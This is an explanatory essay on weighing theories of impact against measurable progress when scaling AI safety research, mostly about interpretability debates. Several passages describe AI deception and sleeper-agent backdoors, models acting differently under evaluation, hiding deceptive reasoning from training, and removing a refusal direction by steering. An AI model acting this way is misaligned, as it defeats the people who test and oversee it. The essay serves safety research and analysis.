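# Deciding which AI safety research to scale up: accounts of impact versus measurable progress

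## Two kinds of reason for scaling up a line of research

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is about catastrophes, particularly the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than they are. AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic do some of this research. Universities and non-profit institutes do more of it, often with money from charitable foundations. None of them can fully pursue every idea, so each has to decide which lines of research will get more people, computing power and money.

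People give two kinds of reason for scaling up a line of AI safety research. One is an account of how the work would lower the risk of catastrophe. The other is that the work is already producing clear results, each of which suggests the next experiment. Some research has both, and the hard cases are strong on only one. Interpretability research, which tries to find out what goes on inside AI systems, is a useful example because its leading teams argued publicly about these two kinds of reason in 2025.

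### What a large commitment involves

Trying an idea takes little time. In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Ethan Perez describes experiments that take a day, a couple of hours, or only a few messages to a model. Perez works at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and why they matter to him, sends the document to colleagues, and decides from their reactions whether to continue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, according to its 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

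Scaling a bet means moving a line of research from a few exploratory projects to a large commitment of people, compute (computing power) or money, usually for years. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on a single technique, the sparse autoencoder, before deciding that it did not justify the field's level of investment. The technique can also require a lot of compute. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it needs a separate network for every layer of the model under study, and that each of these networks typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. When they wrote, nobody had published an attempt to cover every part of a model, so the total compute needed was unknown.

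Researchers may be the scarcest input. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which Google DeepMind singles out as unusually successful at exploratory work, had five members. When teams are that small, ten people taking up one method leave a noticeable gap elsewhere.

In most applied sciences, somebody eventually finds out whether the work succeeded. A drug company, for example, tests its drug on patients who have the disease. Safety researchers mostly cannot run an equivalent test, because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet and will probably differ in kind from today's. They can imitate only a few features of the future situation. To rehearse studying a system too clever for its human overseers, for instance, experimenters can agree not to look at a current model's outputs and to show them only to a weaker model. If powerful systems arrive and no catastrophe follows, it will still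 be hard to say which research, if any, deserves the credit.

### Theory of impact, traction and two directions of reasoning

A *theory of impact*, which many writers call a theory of change, is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a lower risk of catastrophe. Charities use similar reasoning. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can say that people will sleep under the nets, that fewer mosquitoes will bite them, and that fewer of them will therefore die of malaria. An outsider can dispute any of those steps. In AI safety the standard is often looser. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, a 2023 list of the tests that Dane Sherburn applied to his own ideas, starts with whether there is a "believable story" in which the project reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. According to the list,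 a rough estimate in "microdooms" is even better, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome.

*Empirical traction* is repeated, checkable progress on a problem, whether or not anybody knows what the progress is for. A home baker who changes one thing each week, and whose loaves get better each week, has traction on bread whether or not the household needs more of it. Sherburn's list also contains a good test for experiments, which is to imagine the possible results and ask whether any of them would change the researcher's mind. If none would, the experiment brings no traction, however smoothly it runs.

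*Backchaining* means choosing work by reasoning backwards from the desired end state, as a traveller uses her flight time to work out when to leave home. *Forward-chaining* means choosing work that researchers can investigate now with useful feedback.

Backchaining and forward-chaining describe how somebody arrived at a project, while a theory of impact and a record of traction are reasons for expanding it. Backchaining tends to go with a theory of impact and forward-chaining with traction, but a project that began with forward-chaining can acquire a theory of impact later. Perez works in both directions, which he calls top-down and bottom-up. Some of his work on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being trained or tested) began when he thought of a question, put it to a model and found the answer interesting. He knew that other researchers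 cared about the topic, but he had not ranked it against the alternatives. His work on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to users who try to defeat its safeguards, began with his expectation that such attacks would do serious damage before long. But he chose the method by trying things, and early results helped decide whether his team would train the model to resist attacks, put a monitor over it or use its internal workings. Perez could not say what proportion of his recent work was top-down or bottom-up.

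### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of both to explain the network's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues define success as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's decisions well enough to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. *Ambitious interpretability* aims to understand networks fully or almost fully.

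Reading a network one neuron at a time fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks pack in more features than they have neurons, which works as long as each feature is rarely active. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo this packing. It rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at any moment, and then reconstructs the original activations from the list. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name. But the reconstruction loses information, and nobody can be sure that the lost part is unimportant.

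A *probe* is simpler. Researchers label examples (as true or false statements, for instance), record the model's activations on each, and train a basic classifier to predict the label from the activations. Probes are relatively easy to build, but they can find only what somebody thought to label. They also detect correlation, so a probe may pick up information in the activations that the model never uses.

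A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, chat models have a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and removing it makes a model much more willing to comply. Researchers can do this without knowing how the rest of the model works, so Google DeepMind classes some steering work as a use of model internals rather than as interpretability.

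### A simple model of the choice

A rough formula separates the questions that a decision to scale involves:

**Value of scaling = P(the method reaches its technical aim) × P(that aim reduces risk, if reached) × size of the reduction − cost**

The chance of *technical success* is the probability that the method reaches its aim, and *relevance* is the probability that reaching that aim reduces risk. Traction is evidence about technical success, and a theory of impact is an argument about relevance.

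Suppose two methods, A and B, cost the same and each would reduce risk by the same amount if it worked, so they differ only in how likely they are to work. The numbers are invented.

| | Technical success | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Method B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| A after a run of good results | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| A after the same results, with relevance doubled | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

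Method B is ahead of method A, although A would look like the better bet to anyone who visited both laboratories, because A's experiments usually work. A run of good results for A would not change the order, and even certain technical success would only bring it level with B, at 0.05. Doubling A's relevance would immediately put it ahead, at 0.06 without new results and 0.09 with them. A better argument might double A's relevance, as might the discovery that developers can use the method on a system they are about to release.

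None of this favours theories of impact in general. B's weak factor is technical success, and a few experiments that raised it from 0.1 to 0.2 would double B's product to 0.1. Because the factors multiply, new information is most valuable where a factor is small and could realistically change. A's researchers should therefore debate what their method is for, while B's should run experiments.

Relevance is the harder factor to estimate. It usually depends on several steps, whose probabilities multiply too. If there are five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is about 0.33. A theory of impact is also easier to invent than an experimental result. Richard Ngo (2026) warns in *What just happened?* that researchers can readily rationalise almost any project, because the future could unfold in so many ways that they can focus on the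 ones that suit them.

Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, gives the example of WebGPT, a language model built there around 2021 that could browse the internet. As he remembers it, John Schulman justified the project as alignment work roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT then became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI development. If faster development raises the risk, the "size of the reduction" in the formula can be negative. This is one participant's account, and Paul Christiano, who worked on the human-feedback training that both systems used, disputes part of it. He has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without that training. The warning about rationalisation holds whoever is right. A theory of impact should raise an estimate of relevance only to the extent that somebody has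 tried to find flaws in each of its steps.

One piece of evidence can bear on both probabilities in the formula. If a method works on a realistic safety problem, that is some reason to raise both, so it matters what kind of test the method has passed.

### Where four kinds of research stand

Some tests of a method depend on the method itself. An SAE researcher can report that the reconstruction has become more accurate, or that a certain feature seems to represent deception, but someone who doubts SAEs has little to check. Other tests can be checked without trusting the method. If the researcher predicts that a particular change will make the model lie less often, anybody can count the lies. A line of research can have either kind of test, with or without a theory of impact, which gives four positions.

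| | An outside task checks progress | No outside task checks progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory of impact stated** | Pragmatic interpretability | Theory aimed at the hardest problems |
| **Theory of impact not stated, or only a general hope** | Curiosity-led research that ends in a test | Most SAE research of 2024 |

The best-known theoretical programme belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. According to Ngo, Nate Soares of MIRI said in 2015 that its research was guided by asking what would remain unsolvable even if the challenge were far simpler. The theory of impact for the programme as a whole is that people need a much deeper understanding of intelligence before they can make a very powerful system safe. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, cautioned readers against drawing direct links from individual results to applications, and no task on current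 models measures the programme's progress.

SAE research had traction in the sense that its numbers improved. But those numbers measured how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from a few features, and Google DeepMind later could not name a safety goal that a lower error would bring closer. The placement of SAE research in the bottom row is debatable, because the team hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable and that this would eventually help, which a generous reader could count as a theory of impact.

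Curiosity-led research belongs on the left only if it ends with a test. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a last check but of little help before that. In one project he supervised, researchers started from the question "What is the Assistant?", spent a month or two without a clear goal, and found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona. They had nothing to test until they found that direction. They could then test, for example, whether holding the model to it makes the model harder to manipulate. Without such a test, the project would belong in the bottom right.

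Focused projects in *pragmatic interpretability*, the approach of Google DeepMind's team, start from a theory of impact, although the name may suggest that the team simply follows whatever works. The researchers then pick a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well if achieved, and a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models whose results should track progress toward the North Star. In the team's own example, the theory is that developers need to measure how well aligned future models are. One obstacle is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. The North Star is therefore to stop models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. The word "proxy" is a reminder of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking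 its target once people optimise for it.

The team is pragmatic in that it accepts partial understanding if that solves the problem, and requires a new technique to beat the *baseline*, the simplest existing method, before anyone adopts it. Exploratory projects can start with just a setting that looks useful under several theories of impact, without committing to one, but they too must arrive at a proxy task. If the agreed period of exploration ends without a proxy task, the team advises extending it once, for a fixed time, and then stopping.

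## The case for requiring an account of how a method reduces risk

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists about twenty arguments Neel Nanda had heard for how interpretability might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nanda, who then worked at Anthropic and later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote it in one to three hours. Most entries are a sentence or two long, so the reader has to fill in the steps from interpretability to lower risk.

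A small discussion group rated the entries and put "force-multiplier on alignment research" first. When a model gives a misaligned answer, researchers look inside it to see what went wrong, which gives them richer data and speeds up their experiments. This assumes that looking inside the model finds the cause sooner than more behavioural tests would, and that knowing the cause suggests a remedy. The group put auditing for deception second, in which researchers examine a model's internals for signs that it is deceiving its developers. Another entry, "better prediction of future systems", assumes that the mechanisms in today's models follow regularities, something like scientific laws, that will still hold in larger ones.

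Other entries depend on what people outside the laboratory do. In "coordinating a slowdown", researchers find a model that seems aligned but is deceptive, and the field becomes more cautious. This works only if such a model turns up early enough, outsiders accept the evidence, and rival companies act on it together. In "microscope AI", developers train a system on a complex task, work out how it does the task, and then do the task themselves without deploying the system. This requires them to extract the system's knowledge and be willing to give up the income from deployment.

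A list this long can make a method seem more likely to reduce risk than it is. If ten independent theories each had a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 40%. But these theories are not independent, because nearly all of them depend on someone reliably understanding the internals of a large model and would fail together if nobody could.

The list did inspire an exercise at a workshop in the summer of 2023, in which people interested in studying model internals had to think through what they were aiming for and why. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) describes the exercise.

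### Where two of the theories fail

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, answered Nanda's list almost entry by entry. In one entry, Nanda asks whether anybody needs a theory of impact at all, since it is hard to imagine a world where understanding opaque systems would not help. Segerie's strongest point is his reply that he could imagine such a world, one where money is limited and researchers have other things to do. He thought too many people were doing interpretability research and that they would get further on almost every goal on the list by some other method, though he did not want the research to stop.

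Neither author wrote out the theories step by step. Two of the theories go roughly as follows, with the step Segerie thought weakest in bold.

| Step | Auditing for deception | Predicting future systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers can identify features and circuits in a trained model | Researchers find the mechanism behind something a current model does |
| 2 | They find enough of them that nothing important is missing | **The mechanism reveals a change that behavioural tests have not already shown** |
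| 3 | **They can tell from these parts whether the model is deceptive** | The same regularity holds in larger, later models |
| 4 | The developer repairs the model or withholds it | Developers have time to prepare |

A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out a small task inside the network. Segerie argued that even a complete list of circuits and features would not reveal deception, because no single part is dangerous. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Situational awareness probably draws on many ordinary features, such as the date, the model's location and what its users need. Removing these features would make the product worse.

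A model may also contain nothing deceptive at the time of the audit. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who compares the model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have a plan for seizing it. Such a model may behave well only because that is a good general policy while somebody is watching. Hubinger had also divided interpretability into eight levels of difficulty. Only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie put the field at level two.

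He preferred to look for deception with prompts and adversarial tests, or to build small deceptive models and study those. He also thought there was about a 60% chance that early human-level systems would do their planning in written English, where people could read it.

Hubinger replied under the post that the alternatives were even harder. A model need not write its deception down legibly, and if developers train it not to write deceptive things, it may get better at hiding them. Leading models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which supports Segerie on one point, that there would be something to read. But Hubinger questioned whether the text would be honest, and Segerie himself had cited evidence that models' written explanations can misstate how they reached an answer.

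The prediction theory fails at an earlier step. Nanda's example was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what came next the last time. Models acquire this ability abruptly during training, which suggests that other abilities could appear abruptly too. Segerie pointed out that researchers saw the jump without interpretability, by measuring the model's error during training and asking it to copy random sequences. Interpretability then showed that induction heads formed at the same time. He said that people also observed grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right, before they explained it. He asked for counterexamples. When he reviewed the post more than a year later, he still knew of none and was over 90% confident that he had been right about this.

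### Indirect routes and possible harm

Segerie's most common answer to an entry is that interpretability is "not the most direct way" to get what it promises. To help companies cooperate, for example, he would work on governance, and he thought that a public statement on AI risk had already done more for coordination than interpretability probably ever would. To set a norm that companies check their systems before release, he would develop behavioural evaluations. These answers follow a principle from charitable giving, that someone with several aims should find the best way to pursue each aim rather than look for one way to pursue them all.

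The principle is sound when a compromise does badly on every aim, but not when one investment serves several. Suppose a team could make ten points of progress on one goal by pursuing it directly, or three points on each of five goals through interpretability. Interpretability would produce more total progress, 15 points compared with 10. If it brought only one point on each goal, it would produce less, 5 points compared with 10. Segerie gave reasons for expecting the smaller figure, but he did not measure it, and he later gave this objection less weight.

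He also thought interpretability might do harm. Insights into how models represent information can help developers make models more capable, and he expected this use to come first because capability is easier to measure than safety. His examples were new architectures that drew on the discovery of induction heads, and a method for speeding up models' answers that closely resembles an interpretability technique. There was also a social risk, since researchers who have spent hours on a mechanism easily feel they understand the model, and a company can point to such work as a sign of responsibility while it builds more dangerous systems.

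There was little evidence that interpretability research speeds up capabilities. Segerie quoted a researcher who had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from one laboratory. In his later review, Segerie concluded that he had probably been wrong about this danger.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, sees some of the same evidence as good news. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the complaint that the field has never improved anything, and his examples include the architectures that came out of the work on induction heads. Those architectures do answer the complaint. But a more capable model is not obviously a benefit to someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risk, which is a good reason to ask for an account of every step from a method to lower risk, and not just for proof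 that the method is useful.

Segerie's last worry was that interpretability attracted newcomers with a background in mathematics or machine learning before they had asked what it was for. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, were on interpretability. Another group's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other topics. An ARENA organiser objected that the projects were there to teach engineering, and that he had personally chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If many newcomers were like him, moving them to a better topic would be harder than Segerie assumed, because some would leave the field. The figures also describe students in one year, and Segerie was less sure that senior researchers were doing too much interpretability.

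### How much would researchers have to explain?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, raised a different objection in a comment on the post. He thinks that mechanistic interpretability, by which he means building up an understanding from small components, "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful". He sees a clearer use for simpler methods that start from the behaviour of the whole model, or from broad patterns in its activations. A partial mechanistic account would have to outperform these methods on a question such as whether the model is deceptive, and he sees no easy way for it to do that.

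In his description of very ambitious success, researchers could split a model into parts, pick any part at random, and nearly always explain it well. He counted an explanation as good enough if it captured 90% of what training put into that part. Someone who had explained the whole model this well could build one that performed as though it had received 90% of the original training compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated that the full explanation would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

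In 2023 the field was far from this. One of its best-known results explained curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines. Greenblatt estimated that this explanation accounted for about 50% of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. He thought it captured well under 10% of what the neurons had learned, because a network makes its easiest gains first and each further reduction in loss takes far more training. Even in the favourable cases researchers had picked, replacing parts of a model with their explanations usually made it perform worse than a much smaller model.

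Segerie gave a similar example. Researchers had traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, chooses between "Mary" and "John" as the last word of a sentence. The resulting diagram covers only that one word, yet it is so complicated that Segerie thought explaining it would take a three-hour video. It also doesn't show why the model was choosing between those two names.

Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, who works on interpretability himself, accepted most of this in a debate with Segerie that autumn, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023). He called interpretability "basically of no practical use for anything" at that time, which he considered normal for a new science. He thought researchers were looking at the wrong units. To find out what software a laptop is running, someone would first translate the transistors' activity back into something like program code,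 rather than ask which transistor belongs to the web browser. Bushnaq expects a similar translation to exist for neural networks, because they do well on data they have never seen. If GPT-3 had only stored its training text in its 175 billion parameters, it would fail on new sentences. It does not fail, so its method must have a description much shorter than the list of its parameters.

This is a reason to think a shorter description exists, but people might still be unable to find or understand it. Segerie thought it would be easier to write a comparable program from scratch, as programmers sometimes replace confusing code instead of repairing it.

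Nearly two years later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the case against the mechanistic approach to a wider public in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They were replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for more of this research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They argued that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following each molecule. A model's weights fill terabytes, while people can only work with a short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that if a short explanation were possible, the model itself could be far smaller, and that shortening the explanation by leaving out rare cases would omit those where accidents tend to happen.

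The dilemma is weaker than it looks because an explanation does not have to fit in one person's head. Nobody knows everything in an airliner's technical manuals, and engineers look up the part they need. Greenblatt's 200,000 pages would be useful if people could search them. Bushnaq would also accept the first half of the dilemma, since he expects people who really understood a language model could write a decent one by hand.

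Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument when they cite the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different kinds in another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed a single task, and the components the team found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

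They want researchers to work from the top down, and they recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or suppress them. The theory of impact is that researchers decide what the model should be like, measure that property in its activations, and adjust it. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but Greenblatt had made a similar exception for top-down methods in 2023. Probes and steering vectors are also top-down methods, so the critics have no objection to a good deal of what other people call interpretability.

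Potts answers the complexity argument by comparing neural networks with living things. Biologists keep studying organisms that they did not design and cannot inspect completely, whereas engineers built neural networks and can examine every number in them. Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025) replies more specifically that an engineer can judge whether a bridge will stand without knowing how the crystals in its steel are arranged, because small-scale details affect the large structure only through a few quantities such as strain and heat. If neural networks also have separate scales, deception would probably be a large-scale behaviour. Perhaps only a handful of such behaviours are active for each word the model produces, so checking every word could take little computation.

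Vaintrob offers this as one of several stories about how networks might work, and gives none of them more than a 50% chance of being right. He wants to show that an argument against the whole field has plausible exceptions. He concludes that "some amount" of fundamental research is worth doing, which Segerie had already granted.

### Is the value missing, or has nobody stated it yet?

Even if Segerie was right about every entry on Nanda's list, it would follow only that nobody had stated a good theory of impact for interpretability by August 2023. A good one might still have turned up later. Several of Segerie's objections amount to saying that he cannot see how a technique would help, and Richard Ngo replied that people often cannot see the uses of a discovery until someone has made it.

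Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more detailed answer of this kind. Segerie had asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability teams to achieve. Shah, who was not speaking for the company, described the work as a bet on new *affordances*, meaning things that alignment researchers cannot do yet but will be able to. If a tool could reliably show what a model was thinking about, two models debating a question could criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. If an AI system caused a serious incident, investigators could find out whether it had deceived people or merely lacked a relevant fact. Shah does not choose projects by reasoning backwards from these examples, because he thinks it very hard to predict which tools several more years of work will produce. He likes to try interpretability on practical tasks, even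 ones where other methods would do better, because researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at them.

Nanda later said he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He thought it better to have many possible uses in mind than to plan backwards from one fragile theory.

The argument that we will find uses for interpretability tools is a reasonable defence of a small programme. It is a weaker defence of a large one, because the same is true of most basic research. Comparing interpretability with other work requires an estimate of how often such tools reduce risk, and Shah doesn't offer one. His practical tasks help more, since they can at least show whether the tools do anything.

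Shah also pointed out that Segerie's standard would rule out much more than interpretability. Any technique for building aligned models might help to build more capable ones, and a model trained against any check may learn to fool it. Segerie largely accepted this. He thought that most alignment research mattered less than governance, and had written about interpretability partly because it was a narrower target. But he acknowledged that he gave little argument for his own recommendations, which included public outreach, technical work for regulators and frightening demonstrations of what AI can do. Theories of impact can be used to rank research only if everyone has to state one, including the person who proposes the requirement.

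His claim that other methods do the same jobs better is a comparison, so experiments can settle it, and for some time they supported him. When Segerie reviewed his post around the end of 2024, he could not name one mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. Potts, an enthusiast for interpretability, conceded in August 2025 that he had no safety success story to offer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with whatever they said, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. Nobody is publicly known to have found a responsible circuit. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of adversarial testers in the near term. He would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long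 term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise.

These findings show that interpretability had done little for safety at the time each was made. That is a stronger claim than that nobody had thought of a use for it, but it does not show that interpretability could never help. Bushnaq had predicted a period in which it would be useless, and a few exceptions had begun to appear. Segerie's review mentions probes that caught "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and he was surprised by how well the probes worked. In 2023 he had cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero as proof that people do not learn new ideas from a network's internals. A later team, made up mostly of researchers from that study, found concepts inside AlphaZero that strong players did not know, and the players improved by studying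 them.

The review made him more optimistic overall. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had worked better than he expected, and he now thought researchers might one day list all of a model's features. But he had no better theory of impact, because he still could not see how anybody would get from such a list to an argument that the model was safe. A model with a hidden trigger may show no sign of deception until something sets it off. In the formula for scaling a bet, he had raised his estimate of technical success but barely changed his estimate of relevance. SAEs then performed disappointingly on several practical tasks, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were making SAEs a lower priority.

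DeepMind's experience with SAEs is probably the best evidence for this position. If the team had started by writing out the steps from better SAEs to reduced risk, it would have seen much sooner that it could not connect better reconstruction to a safety goal. But because theories of impact are easy to rationalise, the team also needed to agree on an experiment to test the doubtful step, and to run it before committing most of its people.

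## The case for letting curiosity and feedback choose the problems

In a 2023 comment under Segerie's essay, Richard Ngo said he thought alignment researchers did too much backchaining and too little forward-chaining, and that most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault. Someone can accept this complaint about balance and still write theories of impact. Ngo even agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

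Ngo raised a stronger objection in December 2025, after Google DeepMind's team published its case for pragmatic interpretability. He commented that he distrusted the way the team reasoned, in terms of theories of change, having the most impact, comparative advantage and results within about ten years. He expects this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which he thinks often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before either theory existed, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thought the time limit would also leave them with a sense of scarcity and tension.

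In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for.
2. People who must justify their work by its expected effect on risk will therefore tend to avoid the research that leads to such discoveries.
3. Curiosity about deep questions leads to them more often than planning does.
4. Making advanced AI safe depends on discoveries of this kind, or would at least be much more dependable with them.
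5. So more safety researchers should follow their curiosity, without having to produce a theory of impact first.

Ngo never set out this argument in steps, and he called the part about Newton and Darwin a provocative version of his claim. Historians can test whether people foresee the uses of discoveries. Ngo and his main critic disagree most about whether AI safety needs such discoveries, which is a question about AI rather than history.

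David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, also replied to DeepMind. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how Galileo improved a Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification in 1609. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the instrument let people see ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Galileo then turned it from ships to the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau regards AI as a second example of intelligence, one that people can take apart. He wants researchers to use it to ask what thinking is, even if they have no practical reason to.

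Bau does not want all research to be like this. His own laboratory also works on detecting deception and on helping people learn from what AI systems know, and he considers the latter the most important. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been thinking about the major questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, edited the story to say more about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun, and granted that some questions are more important than others. Ranking questions by importance is already part of developing a theory of impact.

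### Feedback and understanding

Galileo's telescope gave him quick, definite answers that bore on a very deep question. Quick, definite feedback and the depth of the question are separate reasons for choosing a problem, and in 2023 they led two people to different views of interpretability.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, made the case for feedback in an essay complaining that hardly anybody was working seriously on alignment. He accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and thought much of the safety researchers' work had little contact with real models. Paul Christiano was looking for mathematical arguments about how networks behave, and MIRI had worked on abstract topics such as decision theory. Aschenbrenner was sceptical of both because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from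 experiments, which often relied on hunches and crude tricks, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He was glad that people were doing mechanistic interpretability, but compared it to studying particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe two hours before the reactor starts.

Aschenbrenner most liked work that began with an idea about future systems. Researchers would ask which methods might still work on a model too clever for people to supervise, then test those methods on current models. His example was an early technique for detecting whether a model is being honest. It didn't rely on human labels, because people couldn't label statements they were unable to check. So he wanted both feedback and a theory of impact. The leading companies planned to improve their existing training methods step by step and to use each generation of AI to help align the next. He thought this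 might work but was too close to improvisation to be the main plan.

Ngo favoured interpretability because he thought it was the best bet for a principled account of how deep learning works, which he considered reason enough to recommend it. Another commenter replied that people who want such an account should look for it directly. They could study mathematical theories of training, such as the neural tangent kernel, which describes how extremely wide networks learn, and use interpretability to find where those theories fail. Ngo doubted that this route was more direct. He argued that a good theory has to connect networks to the world they learn about, and that earlier mathematical work on learning had misled people about whether deep networks would succeed. A third commenter gave an example of such a connection. Researchers had trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game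 Othello and found that it had built a model of the board, which most theories of deep learning gave no reason to expect.

The history Aschenbrenner recounts is good evidence that feedback produces systems that work, but it is also the clearest case of people building something powerful without understanding it. In the formula for scaling a bet, the hope that deep understanding will make AI safer concerns relevance, so successful experiments do little to support it.

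### Does safety need breakthroughs?

Most of Ngo's 2025 comment was about other parts of the field, where he saw a "marginalist" mindset. His examples included model evaluations, forecasting, frightening demonstrations of AI capabilities, and SB-1047, a California AI safety bill. He thought most of the field was in effect trying to write a persuasive memo to politicians. He believed people had given up on solving the problem, and that younger researchers might give up without ever learning what they had abandoned. He considered pragmatic interpretability much more principled than his other examples, but a step in the same direction.

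Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had also answered Segerie in 2023, wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people really do expect marginal work to reduce risk substantially. Shah believes that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal work. He named several lines of work that could each prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its developers. He accepted that people might not know beforehand that these methods would be enough.

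Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because he had used it to mean two different things. Some work has mainly *political* results, such as better evidence for legislators, and he thinks it isn't even meant to solve alignment. *Engineering-type* work is meant to make models more aligned, and he put nearly everything on Shah's list in this category. He wants more *science-type* work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeds, will let people know in advance that they are safe. Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes a lot of what most people would call science. Ngo worries that a pragmatic interpretability project can shift from one category to another. Researchers who stop a model from behaving differently when tested might be helping to fix it, or they might end up producing evidence to convince politicians and company leaders.

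Ngo claims that work has to aim at something principled to be "robustly positive". He does not believe that everyone will die unless somebody first works out the principles of intelligence, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Within AI safety, he thinks only mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it means to be an agent with goals) clearly meet his standard. He cannot tell whether evaluations, training on human feedback and almost all governance work do good, do harm or have no net effect.

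Shah found this combination of views strange. He assumes that the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the situation improves. Improvements barely help near the bottom of the curve and are hardly needed near the top, but even small ones matter in the middle. On the standard curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), raising *x* by 0.1 lifts a 50% chance of success to about 52.5%, but a 1% chance only to about 1.1%. Someone who thinks ordinary engineering is nearly useless should therefore usually think disaster is nearly certain, but Ngo does not think it is.

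Shah allowed for exceptions, such as believing that the problem is almost certainly either very easy or hopeless, or that people have almost no ability to tell which projects are improvements. He thought few people would hold these views, but Ngo's is close to the second. The curve shows how much a change in *x* matters, but Ngo doubts that people know whether their work raises or lowers *x*. Suppose ten projects each move *x* by one step. If one of them does harm, the net gain is still eight steps, but if five do harm, it is zero, even in the middle of the curve.

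Shah accepts that any group of safety researchers has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expects their work as a whole to reduce risk substantially. Ngo has no comparable figure. He can point to WebGPT, but that is one case, and people who were there disagree about it. His position is consistent, but he would need evidence that safety work often backfires to persuade anyone who shares Shah's starting point.

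### Curiosity also helped to build AI

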